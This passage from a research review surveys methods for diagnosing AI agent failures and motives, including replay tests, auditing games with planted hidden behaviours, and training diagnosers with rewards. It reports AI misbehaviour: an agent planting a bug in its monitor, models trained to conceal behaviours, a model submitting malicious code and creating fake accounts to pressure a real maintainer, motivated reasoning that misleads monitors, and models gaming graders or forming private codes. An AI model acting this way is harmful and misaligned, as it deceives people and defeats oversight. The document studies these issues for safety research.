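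*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tries three replacements at each step and holds the step responsible if any of them leads to success. It reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures. But 354 of those repairs were on three benchmarks where it predicted the outcome instead of rerunning the task, so they still depend on trusting a judgement. Counting any success in three tries also means a step can be held responsible by chance. If a useless replacement had a 10% chance of being followed by success, at least one of three would be followed by success 27% of the time.

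Replay can also locate a cause without anyone supplying a correct action. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) has the same model choose again many times at a given step and measures how often the outcome changes. Choosing again at an early step also changes everything after it, so even irrelevant early steps seem to matter. Shah therefore picks as the cause the latest step at which a new choice still makes a detectable difference.

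In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to obey and then calls the refund tool. The outcome is already settled by the time of the call, so the method identifies the decision as the cause. This is another definition of the cause, and in the $8 run it might point to step 5 instead of step 4, if an agent choosing again at step 5 would sometimes open the newer policy.

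Some failures happen only if two steps both go wrong. If either step is chosen again while the other stays wrong, the step chosen again looks fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility with Shapley values, which average each step's effect over all combinations of steps held fixed and chosen again. In a simulated case with two such steps and one irrelevant one, the two steps received values of 0.44 and 0.45, and the irrelevant one received about 0. So far Shah has validated the method only on simulated cases, and it does not cover tools with real side effects.

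Repeating only the recorded commands, without calling a model, takes less computation. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) do this in *VERSE* to test whether a coding failure depends on a particular step. They remove or replace the step and replay the rest. In a related study, they looked for the smallest part of each failed run that still made the same tests fail. The median run shrank from 129 steps to 8, although in that study the agent continued by itself after the last kept command. A diagnosis that blames a step outside the kept ones is suspect, but it could still be right because a different set of steps might also reproduce the failure. Reading alone was much less precise, with a model naming the planted faulty step or one next to it only 57.3% of the time.

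### Turning a written diagnosis into a prediction

*DoVer*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), comes closest to testing the written diagnosis itself. A model reads a failed run and writes down which step went wrong and why. It then turns that explanation into a changed instruction or plan for the coordinating agent, and the run continues from there three times. The result decides the label:

- Validated: at least two of the three runs succeed.
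- Partially validated: fewer than two succeed, but at least two carry out the change and get more than 20% further through the task.
- Refuted: at least two carry out the change but get no more than 20% further.
- Inconclusive: anything else, usually because the agent didn't carry out the change.

In 234 tests on web tasks, 21% of the explanations were validated, 7% were partially validated, 20% were refuted and 53% were inconclusive. One refuted explanation was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and when told to open it again, it did so and the run still failed. In one inconclusive case, the agent was told to jump to the bottom of a page but had no tool for that, so the test couldn't show whether the explanation was correct.

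Ma and colleagues did not use a placebo. If their agents had recovered unaided as often as ReplayRCA's agents did at random steps, about 19% of useless changes would have counted as validated. The researchers also used models to judge whether the agent had carried out the change and how much progress it had made.

The same approach could test the diagnoses of the $8 refund. Each one implies a change to the run and predicts what will follow:

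| Diagnosis | Change to the run | Predicted refund | Likely refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | open the 2026 policy at step 4 | $16 | $16 |
| Misreading | reread the 2024 policy before calculating | $16 | $8 |
| Delivery-date | reread the order record before calculating | $16 | $8 |
| Vague | none specified | none | cannot be tested |

The change should remove the supposed cause without supplying the answer. Telling the agent to refund $16 would make all three specific diagnoses look right. *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) describes a similar mistake in a debugging system for an agent that is not a language model. The system's tests probed one component at a time in a way that revealed which one was faulty, so two search methods had nothing left to find and performed identically.

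The diagnostician should write down the prediction before the replay, including the steps that lead to the result. The correct diagnosis predicts that the agent will apply the 20 percent rate and pay $16. Checking for that rate would expose a run that reached the right amount by accident, as the Chicago answer may have done.

Two kinds of control are useful. Repeating the original action shows how often the agent recovers by itself. Adding an irrelevant action, such as rereading the customer's message, shows whether any interruption would have helped. Pakhomov and Nijkamp mention one method, REFLECT, that tests both a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step.

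They also describe the reverse experiment, which puts the supposed error into a run that didn't contain it. If the diagnosis is right, an agent that paid correctly after opening the 2026 policy should underpay when given the 2024 policy instead. A diagnosis that passes both tests has much better support than one that passes only the repair test.

New runs can test the prediction even if nobody can restore the original run. The shop could remove the 2024 policy from its folder and give the agent fresh complaints about late orders in a test system. The underpayments should stop under the correct diagnosis but continue under the misreading and delivery-date diagnoses. If the agent had been underpaying in a third of such cases, it would get ten refunds in a row right by luck less than 2% of the time.

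## Judging explanations of motives and hidden tendencies

Some diagnoses explain a failure by what the agent was trying to achieve. Someone might write of the $8 refund that "the agent stopped looking once it had found a low rate, because it was trying to save the shop money." Every line of the trajectory is consistent with both this and the correct diagnosis, which is that the agent just never opened the newer policy. Replaying step 4 with the 2026 policy in front of the agent might not distinguish the two diagnoses, because the agent could well pay $16 under either one. A better test is a fresh set of complaints in which the outdated policy is more generous. A careless agent would stop at the old document about as often as before, while an agent trying to save the shop money would open the new one more often.

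These explanations require different fixes. If the agent was careless, the shop can delete the old file. If the agent favours the shop, deleting the file corrects only one kind of underpayment, and somebody should also check the agent's other decisions about money.

In their 2026 work on "model forensics", which investigates the motives behind models' actions, Aditya and Gerson start with a more serious case in which a laboratory catches its coding agent putting a bug into the code that monitors it. This looks like scheming, meaning covertly pursuing an aim the developers would reject, but models often do strange things because they are confused. A laboratory that mistakes scheming for confusion might rewrite a prompt and keep using a dangerous model. The opposite mistake could lead it to withdraw a model that only needed clearer instructions.

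### Why the model's own account is not enough

Asking the agent for its reasons is a good way to get ideas about its motives, but the answer is weak evidence. In an experiment by Aditya and Gerson, the model Kimi K2.5 endorsed many motives for the same action. The motive it cited most often was not the one with the largest measured effect on its behaviour.

A confession can also be false. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) adjusted some models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, to push the models towards honest answers. The adjusted models often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and investigators wasted effort on these false leads.

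### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a tendency in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The planted tendency is the reference answer. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. People can play each game only once because they know the answer afterwards, so AuditBench uses a model as the diagnostician.

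AuditBench has 56 models, made by training Llama 3.3 70B in four ways for each of 14 behaviours. One model flatters every user, another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model by chatting with it, sometimes with an extra tool, and keeps notes on suspicious patterns. After writing 25,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, it narrows its findings to at most ten predictions. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sees the predictions and the true behaviour, and the investigation succeeds if any one prediction matches. There were 16 investigations of each model with each of 13 sets of tools. These are four of the results:

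| What the investigator could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries from an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and activations adjusted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The investigator did best with the text-continuation tool because a helper model wrote the openings in bulk. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with plain chat, and it never used the tool in two thirds of those runs.

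Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models learned it from documents describing it, and others from conversations showing it. For models trained on documents, the text-continuation tool succeeded in 82.6% to 86.6% of investigations. For the hardest group, which had learned from conversations, success averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditing method that works on one kind of planted tendency may therefore fail on another, and possibly on tendencies that arise naturally.

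Some investigators saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the investigators mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The error is similar to the misreading diagnosis, except that it concerns a personality trait instead of a document.

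### One right prediction in ten

An investigation passes if any of its ten predictions is right, so the pass rate measures coverage (how often the list includes the true tendency), not precision (the share of predictions that are correct). If every investigation listed ten different tendencies and only the planted one was real, about 6% of all predictions would be correct even with the best tool. A laboratory that acted on such a list would spend most of its time on tendencies the model doesn't have.

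That figure may be too harsh. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Llama had oddities before the extra training. An investigator could therefore report a real problem that nobody had planted. The extra training can introduce problems too. In an earlier version of the benchmark, faulty training data caused some models to continue past their answer and write the user's next message. The researchers found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, then corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. A report of this fault would have been correct but still scored as a failure.

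A list of ten can also succeed by luck. Each of the 14 behaviours accounts for four of the 56 models, so a fixed list that matched five behaviours would succeed on 20 models, or 35.7%, the same score as plain chat. Five of the behaviours resemble well-known faults of language models: flattery, agreeing with users who are wrong, encouraging emotional attachment, inventing citations, and writing code that only appears to solve a problem. Someone who had never seen the models could easily include all five.

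Whether that list would pass depends on the grader. Its instructions rule out "vague or general observations" and require a prediction to capture the core of the behaviour. But one planted behaviour is inventing citations about AI safety, and the instructions don't make clear whether "invents citations" would count. The investigator's instructions are stricter and require it to name what triggers the behaviour. If a grader had an independent 2% chance of wrongly accepting each false prediction, it would also pass about 18% of ten-item lists in which every prediction was false.

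The paper reports no comparison of the grader's verdicts with people's, and no score for an investigator without access to the model. Both would be easy to obtain. People could label a sample of the lists that the grader marked. For the score, the investigator could write ten predictions before sending its first message. Alternatively, the grader could mark each existing list against the 13 behaviours that the model did not have, and any matches would show how often a list passes by luck.

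Luck is unlikely to explain the differences between tools, since the same grader marked every list, and it is least plausible for unusual behaviours. With plain chat, the investigator rarely discovered that one model praises only Anthropic's researchers. With a tool that had the model write messages as if it were the user, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of that model and 14 of 16 of another. Plain chat reliably finds flattery, emotional attachment and self-promotion, but these are also easy to guess, so a score without access to the model would be most informative for them.

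### Investigating a motive nobody planted

Aditya and Gerson built situations in which models reported wrongdoing, deceived people about sabotaged evaluations, cheated by taking shortcuts, or deliberately performed badly. Each action had several plausible motives. Aditya and Gerson had not planted any of these motives, so they had no reference answers.

The researchers first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to form hypotheses about its motive. They then change the prompt or the files the model reads, run the model many times, and measure how often the behaviour occurs. If the model acts out of concern for investors, for example, removing the risk to investors should make the behaviour less common.

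In their most detailed example, a company asks Kimi K2.5 to make a funding email as persuasive as possible. In the company's files, Kimi finds a legal review showing that the main client uses the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi sometimes adds a warning to the email, which the researchers count as whistleblowing. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, grades Kimi's actions.

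| Change to the situation | Whistleblowing |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Mundane text in place of the surveillance content | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several possible motives removed together | about 3% |

Removing either legal concerns or the risk to investors lowered the rate by only about ten points. Aditya and Gerson conclude that ethical concern is the largest single motive but not the only one.

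How often Kimi included a warning also depended heavily on who would receive the email. It included one in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter, 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords. A purely ethical motive should have produced more even rates, and a wish for public accountability should have produced more warnings to the reporter and the regulator. The researchers therefore think the recipient's financial stake matters.

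Aditya and Gerson also investigated a case of deception by DeepSeek R1. They had written some earlier behaviour into its record, and they think R1 deceived in order to stay consistent with it. None of the other models they studied did this. A developer who accepted this explanation would look at what the record contained before concluding that R1 deceives people generally. But Aditya and Gerson caution that their method can only sometimes find a single decisive factor, and that more complex cases are much harder.

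### Knowing what an edit changed

An edit meant to remove one motive may remove others too. Taking the ethical content out of the legal review also makes the document less alarming and the possible scandal less costly to investors, so some of the 30-point fall could come from weaker financial or legal concerns. Changing the recipient is even less precise, because a board member and a landlord differ in financial stake but also in authority over the company and in whether anyone would normally send them such information.

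The opposite error is also possible, because an edit can have no effect even when it removes a real motive. Changing Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it produced a noticeable drop once the researchers had removed several stronger motives. Someone who had tested only the change of country by itself would have concluded that the country didn't matter.

Aditya and Gerson recommend combining methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way. Testing one motive with several different edits would also help, since the edits are unlikely to share a side effect. One version could delete the ethical passages, and another could keep them but say that the company has already ended the contract. An edit of similar length that affects no suspected motive would show how much the behaviour varies with wording alone, as the placebo does in a replay.

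Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. Kimi mentioned this suspicion in fewer than 10% of runs, and it behaved nearly the same in those runs as in the rest. The researchers excluded the runs that mentioned it. They distinguish a model that notices an artificial setting from one that works out what the test measures, since only the second can identify which behaviour would improve its result. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, so checking for written mentions can't rule the problem out.

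### Scoring the predictions instead of the explanation

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes, so they don't have to decide whether the explanation is true. In their opening example, the Gemma model makes a coding error, supposedly because the parameter names are misleading. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, and anyone can check this by running the model again.

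Their system, CHIVE, investigates behaviour that nobody planted:

1. It runs a model 30 times on each of a set of prompts.
2. Another model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigating agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments, counts how often the behaviour occurs after each edit, and writes an explanation.
4. A separate model judges how well the experiments support the explanation.

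CHIVE has produced thousands of these investigations. Although each explanation comes with experiments and has been reviewed, Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured results as ground truth. They find the explanations "often compelling" but expect many to be partly wrong or to leave out important details.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then receives a transcript, a description of the behaviour and one proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also make five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. The researchers tried three such tools, all of which had helped investigators in earlier auditing games. Two of them, an activation oracle and a natural-language autoencoder, describe the activations in words. The third, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the activations down into interpretable features.

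None of the tools helped predictors do better than a predictor that only read the transcript. This held for two models under study, three families of predictor and various settings. The tools sometimes provided relevant information. In the Gemma example, one tool's output described the model as probably generating a random integer between two limits, which pointed to the misleading names. But other outputs missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. They usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never how one led to the other.

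Karvonen and colleagues note that most of these behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the tools may be more useful for complex ones. Laboratories also use the tools to find out what a model believed. This experiment doesn't test that directly, but claims about a model's beliefs often imply a prediction. For example, "The model thought it was allowed to bypass the permission check" is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it not thought so. The researchers, who include Anthropic staff, say that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence.

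The experiments can identify large effects but not small contributing ones. If a behaviour occurs about half the time, comparing 30 responses before an edit with 30 after it gives a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

The same approach could grade a written diagnosis. Two copies of a predictor would predict the results of the same edits, but only one would see the diagnosis, and the grade would be the difference between their scores. If the copy without the diagnosis got 13 of 20 edits right and the other got 17, the diagnosis would have added 20 percentage points. A vague diagnosis should add nothing, and a false one should lower the score. The edits would have to be new to the diagnostician, or it could write known results into the diagnosis. For at least one edit, the diagnosis and its most plausible rival should predict different results.

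### Did the model think its target was unreal?

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", which suggested that it acted because it thought they were part of the exercise.

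Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the model's earlier record. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. A simulator supplied all the tool results, so nothing reached the real internet.

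Mythos 5 attacked in every run even when all 16 pieces of evidence that the target was real had been added. After about four pieces on average, it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's limits. If it had attacked because the evidence suggested the target wasn't real, its attacks should have become less common as evidence to the contrary was added.

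The researchers then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (95% interval about 4% to 30%). They are rightly concerned about those three attacks. But the other 22 runs show that changes to the summary could affect what the model did, so it is unlikely that the earlier additions failed just because the model ignored the summary.

This doesn't quite show that Mythos 5 knew its target was real when it acted, because its answers to direct questions came from separate runs. In some of the runs where it attacked, it still described the maintainer as simulated, even after the summary had contradicted this. It may have reached one conclusion when questioned and another while working on the task. The experiment does rule out the more innocent explanation that Mythos 5 lacked evidence and would have stopped if better informed.

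Järviniemi and colleagues think the likely explanation is motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often models used them when answering whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 saw a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

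That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was a real person, so a model could reach that conclusion through sound arguments but needed bad ones to conclude the opposite. A careless model with no motive would therefore show some of the same pattern. A better test would use a task that the model could finish only if the person were real. If its reasoning were motivated, its errors should then favour the conclusion that the person is real. As further evidence, the researchers found that Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, although nothing it had found supported this.

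Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. For the other runs, "it did not consider the consequences" describes the record better than any claim about what the model believed.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in three models. The researchers acknowledge that the whole study also relies heavily on what models wrote about themselves.

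### Anthropic's account and the newer models

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's findings, reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". This is compatible with AISI's explanation, motivated reasoning, which concerns how the model came to think the attack was acceptable. The dishonesty is a separate matter, because creating fake accounts deceives the maintainer whatever the model believed about its target.

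The test setup also contributed. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off safeguards against cyberattacks, and it accepts that these choices partly enabled the behaviour. An explanation based only on the model's motives would leave out the quickest fix, which is to make such attacks impossible during a test.

Anthropic has also investigated separate incidents in its own testing, in which the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that called its target simulated in those tests had at least been told so. Järviniemi and colleagues say that Anthropic nevertheless found a similar bias in Mythos 5's reasoning. They also report Anthropic's warning that such reasoning can mislead monitors. Anthropic's own monitor would probably not have flagged one of these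 incidents, because the model's false justification made its actions look acceptable.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges and measured how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Better training could explain the improvement, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI says it can't tell how much each factor contributed.

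The two explanations predict different results in a test that the newer models don't recognize as a test. Their attack rates should stay low if training is responsible, but rise if they were avoiding attacks only because they suspected a test. AISI is working on more realistic simulations, but this may be difficult, since GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

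## Paying models for correct diagnoses

Few people have time to explain an agent's failures by hand, and agents increasingly do work that few people could check at all. One proposal is to train a model to diagnose failures using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The model reads another AI system's work, writes down what went wrong and why, and receives a reward whenever a grader accepts the explanation. This should make the model better at diagnosis. People could then use it to supervise systems whose work they can't fully check themselves, a goal researchers call scalable oversight.

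Grader errors do more damage in training than in an evaluation. If a grader accepts a third of the false diagnoses in an evaluation, someone who knows that rate can correct the result. In training, the same grader rewards those false diagnoses, so the diagnostician learns to write more of them.

### Critics that help people find mistakes

The idea grew out of work on critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. People who could see a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. In summaries written to mislead, they found the intended flaw 50% more often. The method assumes that checking a critique is easier than finding the flaw. The researchers also found signs that even large models can recognize flaws that they don't mention in their critiques.

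McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, added rewards. Most of the training data for their model, CriticGPT, came from this procedure:

1. A contractor puts a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT wrote, and describes it as a code reviewer would.
2. The same contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code.
3. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and its predictions become CriticGPT's reward.

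Contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique had caught a known bug than on whether it was thorough or free of quibbles. Critics trained without planted bugs performed far worse. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

CriticGPT also invented bugs. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug but also a false one, and models that invented more bugs caught more real ones. To control this tradeoff, McAleese and colleagues generated many critiques of each piece of code and kept the one with the highest score, which was its predicted reward plus a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus gives a more thorough critique with more false claims. The researchers don't know which bonus size would be best for training other models. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques,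 often by deleting comments, produced critiques with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

### When guessing pays better than investigating

A made-up example shows how a grader's errors create an incentive. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct diagnoses and 35% of plausible wrong ones, and each acceptance earns one point. A model that investigates a failure finds the true cause 30% of the time and otherwise writes a plausible wrong diagnosis. It can also skip the investigation and write a plausible guess, which is always wrong.

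investigating: 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.515

guessing: 0.35

Investigation adds only 0.165 points. If it also loses the model more than that, for example through a penalty for each tool call or a limit on the length of the answer, the model scores higher by guessing.

In general, the gain from investigating is

(q − g) × (1 − r − f)

where q is the chance that an investigation finds the cause, g is the chance that a guess is right, and r and f are the grader's false rejection and false acceptance rates. The second factor is the same measure of how well a grader separates correct diagnoses from wrong ones that appears in the correction for pass rates. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

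| Change to the example | Gain from investigating |
|---|---|
| None | 0.165 |
| The grader accepts 10% of wrong diagnoses | 0.24 |
| The grader accepts 70% of wrong diagnoses | 0.06 |
| Investigation finds the cause 60% of the time | 0.33 |
| Investigation finds the cause 10% of the time | 0.055 |
| Guesses are right 20% of the time | 0.055 |

The pessimistic rows are realistic. Most of Jain and colleagues' graders accepted over 75% of invalid programming feedback. A grader that accepted 96% of correct diagnoses and 75% of wrong ones would cut the gain in the first row to 0.063.

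Even a diagnostician that always investigates gets 0.245 of its 0.515 points from wrong diagnoses, so almost half of its reward reinforces mistakes. The false acceptance rate is also likely to rise during training, because a diagnostician that learns from one grader's verdicts will tend towards the wrong diagnoses that grader accepts. A rate measured beforehand on another model's mistakes is therefore probably too low.

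Penalizing wrong diagnoses helps. Suppose a rejected diagnosis loses a point and "cannot tell" scores zero. Guessing then averages −0.30 points, investigating and always answering averages 0.03, and investigating but answering only after finding the cause averages 0.24. We want the last policy, but it requires a diagnostician that can detect when it has found the cause.

If the penalty for investigating is more than 0.24, a model does best by always answering "cannot tell". In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) call a similar outcome the "inaction trap". When they trained a theorem-proving model with penalties for errors and no reward for success, its success rate fell to about zero in all three runs.

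### Scout and the reward for flagging nothing

The same problem arises when the reward covers a label for every step. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model called Scout to read a run, reason about it, and mark each step as correct or incorrect. The labels came from people who had examined real runs, and their agreement on which step contained the first mistake had a kappa of 0.73.

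Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout leaves alone and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it flags. Most steps in a run are correct, which makes some natural rewards easy to exploit. Here are three possible rewards for a run of 30 steps, three of them incorrect:

| Scout's answer | All labels must match | Average of R_c and R_i | R_c × R_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
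| Flags everything | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each step | almost 0 | 0.50 on average | 0.25 on average |
| Flags two incorrect steps and three correct ones | 0 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Flags exactly the three incorrect steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Requiring every label to match gives a model almost no signal to learn from, because one wrong label in 30 reduces the reward to zero. The average gives a reward of 0.5 to a model that flags nothing. Rahman and colleagues chose the product, which is zero if the model flags nothing or flags everything.

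But the product is zero until Scout catches at least one mistake. Their training method compares four analyses of the same run and learns only from differences between their rewards, so four zeros teach nothing. They therefore added a term for the overall verdict:

reward on a failed run = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 if Scout says the run contains a mistake

On a run without mistakes, Scout earns the full reward only if it flags nothing, and flagging anything earns it no reward. On a failed run, the verdict term gives 0.3 even if Scout flags the wrong step. If the training data had no runs without mistakes, Scout would therefore face no penalty for flagging something every time.

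Of six general-purpose models that Rahman and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, none found the first mistake in more than 27% of coding runs or 33% of terminal runs. They report that Scout does better, even on scientific data analysis, which was not in its training data. When Scout chose among an agent's several attempts at each task, the agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench, where the rate went from 75.6% to 78.0%, and on the scientific tasks, where it went from 50.1% to 53.2%. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead there over the next best selector, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is about five tasks. On SWE-bench, its lead over Gemini 3 Flash is three tasks out of 500.

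None of these results shows that Scout explains failures correctly, because the reward depends only on the labels. The reasoning Scout first learned to imitate came from a model that already had the right labels and had to justify them. On the $8 refund run, Scout could get the full reward for flagging the right steps even if it wrongly explained that the agent had misread the policy.

### Critiques that lead to a correct answer

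Another approach is to judge a critique by the result of acting on it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weaker model criticizes the answer, and the strong model revises it. The critique is kept only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is rated relevant and useful under a rubric. The strong model then learns to make the same predictions without the critique as it would with it.

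On instruction-following tasks, this training raised average accuracy from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. Each peak is the highest score among many checkpoints evaluated on the test questions, so both overstate the method's benefit. Jin and colleagues suggest that reasoning problems give a noisier signal because a critique can point in a useful direction without making every later step correct.

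Bad critiques can cancel the benefit. In a separate test without training, a strong model made 16 attempts at each of a set of science questions. It got at least one attempt right on 83.8% of the questions without critiques, 90.4% with critiques, and 83.3% with critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one.

The outcome check resembles replay without a placebo, because it doesn't control for the chance that the model would have reached the right answer on a second try anyway. It doesn't even establish that the first answer was wrong. The strong model in the science experiment got about 38% of the questions right before training. If a revision were no better than a fresh attempt, about 38% of useless critiques would pass the check and would have to be rejected using the rubric. The check also needs a known answer, which is missing in the cases where people most want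 help.

The weak critic in this work never improves because only the answering model is trained. If a diagnostician were rewarded in the same way, a diagnosis would be rewarded only if its repair beat a placebo in replay and its explanation passed a rubric. In the refund case, "Refund $16 at step 6" would pass the replay test but fail the rubric because it gives no cause.

### Good detectors, bad rewards

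A diagnosis can also serve as a reward for the agent. Li and Shi tested this with critics that were copies of the agent, and found that a critic can be good at spotting problems but useless in training.

In one experiment, a small model learned customer-service tasks that it almost never completed at first. It lost points for breaking rules, such as acting before a required check. Either a program or a critic identified the violations. The critic caught every violation, and 94% of its flags were right.

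| Source of the penalties | Violations per run | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Critic that changes with the agent | 0.94 | 0 |
| Critic that stays fixed | 0.93 | 0 |

Because the fixed critic did no better, Li and Shi blame the roughly 6% of flags that were false alarms. This explanation is possible, but the evidence for it is thin. The program's success rate averaged 0.33 across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give.

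A second experiment used simulated airline customers and a critic that looked for failures no simple rule could detect. On finished runs, the critic scored 0.63 on F1, which combines precision and recall, compared with 0.23 for a set of written rules. It failed as a reward, with the agent's score falling from 0.01 to 0 over 20 rounds of training, while the score of an agent rewarded only for the outcome rose from 0.09 to 0.50. Training pushes an agent towards whatever the critic rates highly, and that pressure was absent when the finished runs were produced.

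These critics had at most 4 billion parameters and shared the agent's weaknesses, so a stronger, separate grader might do better. Still, a grader's accuracy on existing diagnoses is weak evidence that it will work as a reward.

### A score that false claims can pass

Natural-language autoencoders describe a model's activations in words. One model writes an explanation of the activations, a second model tries to reconstruct the activations from the text, and a closer match gives a higher reward. This requires no human labels. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) shows that an explanation can score well even if its details are false.

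Dingeto tested explanations from a released system with a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing a specific claim with a false one noticeably lowered the score for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. But paraphrasing hardly affected the score and hiding the content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general topic.

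In a second set of experiments, Dingeto used artificial stories and market scenes in which the truth of every claim was known. In all five standard training runs, the two models developed a private code, meaning false wording that the second model relied on to reconstruct the activations. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

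Rewarding the writer directly for claims that affect the reconstruction didn't help either. The reward went up because the writer arranged its sentences differently, but an independent check found no improvement in the claims. Dingeto had more success training the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations, but on a small pretrained model only 44% to 46% of the resulting statements about those facts were true, up from almost none.

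Rewards for diagnoses could fail in the same way. A reader could reconstruct the $8 refund perfectly from the delivery-date diagnosis, even though the agent never made the mistake that the diagnosis describes. Checking a sample of rewarded diagnoses with a grader that wasn't used in training would help reveal private conventions, and testing each claim separately would reveal false details.

### Adding a critic to help the grader

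If a weak grader rewards too many wrong answers, a second model could argue against them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether this gives better reward labels. In its debates, one model proposes an answer and defends it, and a critic model says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, the grader, then labels the answer right or wrong. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the grader sees only the proposer's answer and defense.

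The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a program can check. The researchers measured macro-F1, the average of the grader's F1 on right answers and its F1 on wrong ones, so a grader that accepts everything scores poorly.

| Proposer and critic | Grader | Task | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 points |
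| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
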